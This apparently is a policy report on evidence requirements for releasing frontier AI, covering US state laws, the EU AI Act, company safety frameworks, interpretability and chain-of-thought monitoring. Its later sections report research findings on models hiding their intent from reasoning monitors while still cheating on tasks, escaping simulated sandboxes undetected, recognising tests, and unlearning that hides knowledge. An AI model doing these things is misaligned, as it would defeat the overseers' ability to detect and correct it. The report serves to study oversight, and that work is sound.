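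The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement needs to include only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not any safety information. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and prohibits the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including its own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework can pass. Because the audit is not tied to any release, a company could release a model and replace it before the next audit.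 Auditors will also have to work out what good practice is. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that AI still lacks the established standards and trained independent assessors of more mature industries.

| Rule | Date in force | Main evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework, and risk summaries at release | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
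| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; full enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Risk assessment and safeguards for the most capable models | Fine; the Commission can also have the model restricted or withdrawn |
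| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Conformity assessment before sale | The company may not sell the system |

### The European rules

Only the last row of the table works like the approval of a drug or a medical device. The EU classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including some in hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market, and for most of these uses the provider does the assessment itself. The rules depend on how the AI is used, so they would cover a hiring tool that runs on a language model but not the model alone.

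None of this applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. That ban keeps products off the market because of what they do, so no evidence would get them approved.

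Most providers of general-purpose models can show compliance by following a code of practice. The code is voluntary, though ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way to do so. The code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the drafters assumed meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to define an acceptable level of systemic risk, determine whether their model meets it, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. This is the closest that current rules come to a release test for a general-purpose model, but the company makes all three judgments itself. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can afterwards require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

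### How company frameworks work

The laws therefore depend heavily on what companies have promised in their own frameworks. These differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. The company tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It compares the results with a threshold it has set in advance.
3. If the model crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on what users can ask and better protection against theft of the model.
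4. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company delays the release or stops development until they are.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%, and a framework that combined the best practice from every company would have scored 54%.

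The thresholds were a particular weakness. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, so an outsider cannot check whether a model has crossed them. Many companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

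These scores describe written frameworks, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods. But SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so the wording matters legally. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

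Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, and critics later cited this in a statement calling the company unsafe. The timing does not establish that the law was the reason. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, which would be reason enough to drop the promise.

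### Proof of safety and proof of danger

A drug company cannot sell a drug without evidence, but under a typical AI framework, a developer can release a model if it finds no evidence of danger. Poor testing can therefore keep a drug off the market but allow a dangerous model to be released. Suppose a test detects a dangerous capability in 80% of the models that have it. The other 20% would be released without extra safeguards. If the developer switched to a worse test that detected only 50%, that share would rise to half.

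Poor testing would not help a drug company in this way, because its product would stay off the market. An AI developer may have a reason not to search thoroughly for problems, because anything it finds could delay the release or later be used as evidence in court. A model that detected testing and hid its capabilities would make the problem worse.

However, the medical approach would be very hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose a regulator listed 1,000 uses and wanted evidence that the model fails less than once per 1,000 attempts in each. By the arithmetic used for driverless taxis, the zero-failure test would take 3 million attempts. A model ten times as safe as required in every use would still fail about 300 times, so it would have practically no chance of passing. A test that allowed some failures would help, but people would soon find a use that was not on the list.

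Testing for a few dangers is far cheaper, and it also favours different models. A medical device maker gains by keeping its product narrow or similar to an older one, whereas an AI developer gains if it can argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once a model could cause one, the developer has to argue either that its safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not attempt it. Both are harder to demonstrate than a low score on a hacking test, so the extra burden falls on the most capable models, whether or not anyone can follow their reasoning.

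### What developers held back in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer restricting a model because of evidence of danger. In April 2026 the company limited it to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gave the restriction some outside support. It reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

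It did not last long for models of that class. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Like the limits on factory robots, these safeguards have a drawback, since a security engineer with a legitimate question may get the weaker model's answer.

OpenAI rates the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", yet customers have been able to use GPT-6.2 Astra since mid-November. The rating seems well founded. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore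 measured what the models can do, but it provides little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

In all three cases, the capability already existed when the company decided what to do about it. The restrictions changed who could use it, for what and when. For about two months, most people had to use something weaker than Mythos Preview, which is a clear example of filtering. The safeguards on Fable 5 are a kind of redesign of the product around the model. We see no sign in these releases that a developer trained a less capable model to avoid a threshold, though such a decision would be hard to see from outside.

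It is also hard to say how much the requirement itself mattered. A company might limit a new model because it is short of computing power, or because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity if criminals use the model. No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back from the public. If Anthropic did so because of its own framework, it had imposed the evidence requirement on itself and could later relax it.

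### Use inside the company

A developer that keeps a model from the public can still use it to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. The state laws regulate this internal use less strictly than a release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, so purely internal use does not trigger the duty to publish risk summaries. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment either. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview probably would count, since the chosen organisations were using the model to protect their software.

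A large developer's framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted similar duties. But all three states exempt these summaries from public records laws, so the public may not find out that a company is using a model it considers too dangerous to sell. The EU code goes further on internal use, because its signatories promise to base decisions about development and use, as well as sale, on whether the risk is acceptable.

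Keeping a model for internal use avoids the release requirements only if the company would otherwise have released it. Every developer uses its models internally first, which is partly how it learns what they can do. But an approval rule that applied only at release would make internal use more attractive. If proving a model safe enough to sell took two years, a developer could spend those years using it to build a better one. Risks inside the company, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it, would remain.

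Developers can also stay outside the laws by keeping their models below the thresholds. A model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations does not count as a frontier model under California law, however capable it is. The EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25 operations. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build more capable models below either threshold, unless legislators update the figures. California's SB 53 does require a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

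### Buyers and insurers

Buyers and insurers could ask for evidence that the law does not require, as Amazon did with warehouse robots. Their contracts are mostly private, so we do not know how often a bank or hospital turns down a language model for lack of evidence. Stelling and colleagues suggest that businesses could use framework scores to judge the liabilities they might take on by building products with a model. These scores would be a weak substitute for testing the model in the buyer's own setting. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether the model summarises its patients' records correctly, which a summary of catastrophic risks does not cover.

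Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and they have little claims history for catastrophes caused by AI. They may find it easier to exclude the risk from their policies than to decide what evidence would make it acceptable. An exclusion would give customers a reason to be careful, but developers still wouldn't know what to prove. A single buyer's refusal would also put little pressure on the developer, who can still release the model to everyone else.

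### Who should have to prove what?

Disagreements about release rules are usually about what should happen while evidence is scarce. In 2024 Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should create new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued more moderately that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. On this view, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict a model.

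Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can readily train a model not to insult a group of people, while subtler prejudice persists in its word associations. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore tend to act on the harms that are easiest to test, much as an approval rule can favour the products that are easiest to test.

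A good record can also mislead when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Under the zero-failure test, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, which is far too high for a crewed spacecraft.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They do not conclude that governments should ban models without evidence, and uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to delay a ban. But they argue that uncertainty is a reason to bring in process rules sooner, because duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence. Without such duties, companies have an incentive not to record dangers, since lawyers could use the documents against them.

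One objection is that these duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of the work. Another objection is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The state laws are close to this position. SB 53 requires risk assessments and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, Illinois has added audits, and New York removed the one substantive ban. The laws also partly accommodate Casado's argument, because a model's output does not count as a catastrophic risk if similar information is publicly available elsewhere. The two camps agree more than their language suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and testing.

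Process rules will produce useful evidence only if companies write something definite in their documents, and Stelling and colleagues' scores suggest that many do not. The rules also don't settle what should happen if the evidence is alarming, or still missing when a company wants to release the model. People who think a catastrophe is fairly likely will want the model held back in both cases, while those who think it very unlikely will point to the benefits lost in the meantime. Kalra and Groves, for example, estimated that delaying driverless cars would lead to more deaths. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* is quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of such a catastrophe because there are no past cases to learn from, so they argue against acting on speculative estimates. But without an estimate, it is equally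 hard to show that releasing the model is the safer choice.

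## Must a model give up performance to be easy to examine?

Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer may have to argue that it would not try to. Outsiders could check that argument more easily if they could follow how the model works. Regulators could require such legibility without sacrificing performance if the most legible models also performed best, but if legibility makes models worse or much more expensive, the requirement could keep better models out of use.

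The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She reasoned that the two often perform equally well on tabular data, which is information arranged in columns, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and history of asthma. The later pneumonia model, with its editable curves, fits this view.

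Rudin's argument does not settle this question for language models. Each column in a hospital table already has a meaning, so a readable model only has to show how much each column contributes. The meaning of a word, though, depends on the words around it, and nobody has built a model out of simple curves or rules that can write software. Comparing existing language models, as Roytburg and colleagues did, doesn't help much either, because the models differ in many ways besides legibility. A better experiment is to make one model easier to follow and measure how much performance it loses.

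### Answers that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran an experiment at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained versions of the model.

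To keep the solutions checkable, the researchers trained two models against each other over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that the same trick is less likely to work again.

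By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. But the prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained purely for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final scores as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained purely for correctness.

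The result also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. Training became unstable with a much smaller verifier, and when the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people became no better at judging its solutions, though that part of the study had design flaws.

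The performance loss may have been large because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee separated the two by training one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form without changing the answer. They tested the models on 1,024 school maths problems.

| System | Correct answers |
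|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator removed almost all of the loss in performance. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more easily, and they used small, older models. They also acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its explanation.

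A translation doesn't record how the solver reached its answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because the reader can check each step, but it would if a company wanted to know why a model had recommended one supplier over another. The translator could give a sensible reason that played no part in the decision, much as medical software could cite a guideline it had not used.

### Networks that people can trace

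Researchers can look inside a model to learn why it acted as it did. This is difficult because a language model contains billions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and nearly all of them are in use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

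The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections.

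The researchers predicted a mistake by reading one model's circuit. The model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. A statistical test would have missed this fault unless someone had thought to include long lists.

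Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If spending rose in proportion, a model that normally costs $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The developer would also pay extra for every answer the model gives, whereas a taxi developer pays for its test trips only once. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

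The trade-off is not fixed, though. When researchers made a model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. They had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes that limit and the extra computing power sparse models need as obstacles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time. That makes sparse models more informative but does not reduce the computing power they need.

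### Are ordinary networks more readable than they seem?

Researchers would need sparse models less if they could interpret ordinary ones. For years most doubted they could, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

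In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Counted this way, roughly 90% of the signals in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata treats as related.

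Design changes meant to improve learning also made one older image model easier to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret at first. Cammarata then retrained it with changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, between 99% and 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret.

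Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion about language models in work for Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron is active in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in a Bible passage about the writer of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, which explains a pairing that would otherwise seem arbitrary. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

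Even if each neuron has a clear job, someone still has to work out how thousands of them produce a decision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that few neurons matter at any moment. In the model tested, keeping only the most active 8% of neurons in the parts of the network in use raised prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. More capable models may therefore take more work to understand, even if their individual neurons are just as clear.

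It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to the leading commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the methods to transfer, but notes that outsiders do not know how those models are built.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Evidence has been much easier to get from a model's chain of thought than from its neurons. Models wrote out their reasoning because it helped them solve hard problems, and people could read it without reducing the model's performance. Developers now use other AI models to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour.

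Developers can spoil this evidence by training on it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that a monitor flagged, it could learn to hide its intent and keep cheating on its programming tasks. The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. The researchers suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the reasoning directly, even when such training would improve behaviour in the short term.

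This can also happen by accident. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible causes, including that chains of thought can leak into the material a grader sees, and that training on the final answer can change the reasoning because one network writes both.

Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned on 2 December that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

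Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the institute told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

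OpenAI's research helps explain the trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning reveals. An earlier OpenAI study had found that this control decreased with further training after the initial stage and was unlikely to be a major risk at the time.

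In these findings, legibility declines as a by-product of making models better, whereas the prover lost accuracy because researchers asked for legibility. To prevent that decline, a developer might have to give up improvements in initial training, which would make the model worse at almost everything. The developer could instead require the model to write out its reasoning, but a model that doesn't need the text to solve a problem might leave out the most important parts. Wang and colleagues caution that both of their measures are imperfect, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning honestly.

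If the written reasoning stops being informative, monitors will have to rely more on what a model does. The institute tested this kind of monitoring by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and 凤凰网 reports that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

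Outsiders often cannot read even the reasoning that models write down. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows its customers summaries instead of the full text, and Anthropic omits the text by default for some models. Companies choose what to disclose, and giving an auditor the full text would not make the model perform worse.

### Could better tools lower the cost?

How much performance a model must give up depends on what people need to examine. The loss is often close to zero for tabular data, and it may be small for problems whose answers a reader can check step by step, if a separate model writes the explanation. Making the whole network of a general-purpose model traceable would currently sacrifice far too much performance. Written reasoning used to require almost no loss, but the loss is growing as models improve.

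Tools that examine an ordinary model after training avoid most of this trade-off because they leave the model unchanged, but so far they are useful only to a limited degree. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who only wants to block harmful text may do better with an opaque detector.

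The neurons were more useful for finding things that test scores don't reveal. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a model could score low enough on a test of dangerous knowledge to stay below a company's threshold for extra safeguards, even though someone could still recover the knowledge.

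Sparse models might also help researchers study ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with a way to convert signals between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest using this method to study one important subject, such as deception, which would take less computing power than explaining everything a model does.

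Anthropic's interpretability team has also narrowed its focus from fully understanding how networks work to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One priority is to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not write down, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

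These tools reduce a model's performance less, but people must do more work to examine it. Even with sparse models, Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and a general-purpose model has far more behaviours than anyone could cover at that rate. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run the experiments on a large scale. That could save researchers much of this time, but a regulator would then need evidence that the agents' explanations were correct.

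## Would evidence requirements reward alignment or the appearance of it?

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. A regulator cannot observe alignment directly, so it would have to judge a model by its test results, its written reasoning or what researchers can find inside the network. Developers would then work on improving that evidence, which they could do by making models better aligned or just better at passing the regulator's assessment.

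### What developers would gain from proof

Customers mostly pay for what a model can do, so a developer probably earns little today by making its model easier to check. If release depended on proof, developers would start to earn money from interpretability, monitoring and verification. Suppose releasing a model is worth $5 billion, and keeping its reasoning readable raises the chance of approval from 50% to 70%. That increase is worth $1 billion on average, so the developer would profit from spending anything less than that on readable reasoning.

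A requirement would also protect careful developers from their rivals. If only one company gives up an efficient but unreadable design, it may lose customers to a company that keeps it. If every developer needs the same evidence, the unreadable design is less attractive to all of them, at least for models they intend to sell.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers measure how well others can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and use them when deciding whether to train or release the model. A developer might reject a new kind of network that reasons in internal numbers instead of text, or explain in its release documents why it went ahead. If a model's reasoning became harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

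Korbak and colleagues think this evidence is worth protecting because a transformer, the usual kind of language model, can carry out a long series of steps only by writing intermediate results into its chain of thought. A harmful plan that needs a lot of reasoning should therefore leave some trace there. Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to, but this is less dependable. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

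OpenAI already relies on monitorability, which Wang and colleagues call "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. If approval depended on those safety cases, any further loss of readable reasoning could cost OpenAI money. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists work that a developer would then have reason to pay for. The developer might change its training to keep the model's reasoning readable, or train a second model to translate it. It would also need tests showing that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing out its steps.

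Evidence requirements would also give developers a reason to pay for outside testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate leading models. A shortage of testers would matter much more to a company that could not sell its product until they finished.

The requirement might even favour alignment directly. If tests are varied and realistic, the simplest way to pass them all may be to behave well everywhere, because a model that behaves well only under test must also be able to tell tests from real use. The strength of this argument depends on how hard that ability is to acquire.

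### Proofs that cover every input

A mathematical proof would remove the problem of test behaviour, because it covers situations that nobody tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three things:

1. A world model describes how the system can affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
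3. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a learned insulin controller, the world model could be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, with wide ranges to cover differences between patients. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls to a dangerous level. If the verifier succeeded, the guarantee would hold for every patient within those ranges. The controller could not pass by detecting when it was being tested, because the proof would also cover its behaviour with real patients.

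Like any formal proof, this one would be only as good as its world model and its specification, and nobody knows how to write either for a general-purpose AI system. The world model would have to predict how people react to advice, and the specification would have to define what counts as misleading them. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, though it need not describe the world completely.

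*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that such models "remain challenging to construct" and suggests guarantees for parts of a system as a more modest aim. Researchers could convert some of what a network has learned into ordinary code and verify the code. They would not be able to convert all of it, just as a physicist can write down a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

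More recent work has not removed these difficulties. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and cites early results on measuring a learned model's errors, but presents the full system as a vision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. If a regulator demanded this kind of proof now, it would favour narrow systems even more than the zero-failure test favoured the fair-weather taxi.

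### What a safety case for alignment looks like

Developers have begun to write safety cases that combine weaker kinds of evidence. Anthropic published its first attempt as practice for commitments it might make later. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of a misaligned model contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes a more detailed argument. Its main claims are roughly these:

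1. The company's models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret.
2. The misalignment that the company knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, which the company has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts should cause little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
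6. If claim 3 is wrong, safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

The last of these claims relies heavily on the third. Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, and only one depends on its assessment of the model's alignment. The others draw on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, and on the way it trained these particular models. Using several kinds of evidence is a strength, since a model that fooled the assessment would not automatically undermine the other three arguments.

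The argument from earlier models is similar to the use of a predicate device in medicine. It is reasonable when the new model resembles the old ones, but Anthropic says in the report's limitations that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

Outside scrutiny of these arguments is still thin. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had an unredacted report and other materials when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the August report when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, though it redacted nothing and METR did not change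 its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the company's argument can find faulty reasoning but may miss evidence the company left out. If approval of a valuable model depended on the review, the company would have a stronger motive to omit evidence.

### What happens when passing is the goal

An evidence requirement is useful for selecting aligned models only if they pass much more often than misaligned ones. Imagine 100 candidate models, of which 20 are misaligned. Aligned models pass the test 95% of the time, so 76 of the 80 get through. The table shows how the result changes with the number of misaligned models that pass.

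| What happens to misaligned models | Aligned models approved | Misaligned models approved | Misaligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pass | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |
| They recognise the test and 80% pass | 76 | 16 | 17% |
| 10% pass at first; retraining truly corrects half of the rest, and all then pass | 89 | 11 | 11% |
| Retraining changes only test behaviour, and all pass | 80 | 20 | 20% |

In the first row, an aligned model is 9.5 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 4:1 to 38:1. In the second row, it is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass, and the odds rise to 4.75:1. In the last row, every model eventually passes, so a pass leaves the odds at 4:1.

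The pass rate is 78% in the first row, 92% in the second and 100% in the last. A regulator that judged progress by the pass rate would see steady improvement while the share of misaligned models grew almost eightfold.

If the developer discarded every model that failed, the first row of the table would still apply. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training has a strong reason to repair a failed model instead. Retraining can fix the problem, but it can also teach the model to hide it, as OpenAI found when it penalised a model for reasoning that a monitor had flagged. Nobody knows how often real retraining does one or the other, and the figures in the table are only illustrative, but they show why a regulator would need to know how many times a model had failed before it passed and what the developer had done in between.

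The same pressure would apply to monitorability if regulators scored it. Emmons and colleagues warn that their measures of readable reasoning capture a model's default behaviour and do not account for strategic behaviour. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the full chain of thought, because doing so might create pressure to train the text to "look safe". They also caution against preserving monitorability regardless of the consequences. Training a model's reasoning directly might make the model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, and a fixed minimum score could prevent a developer from doing this.

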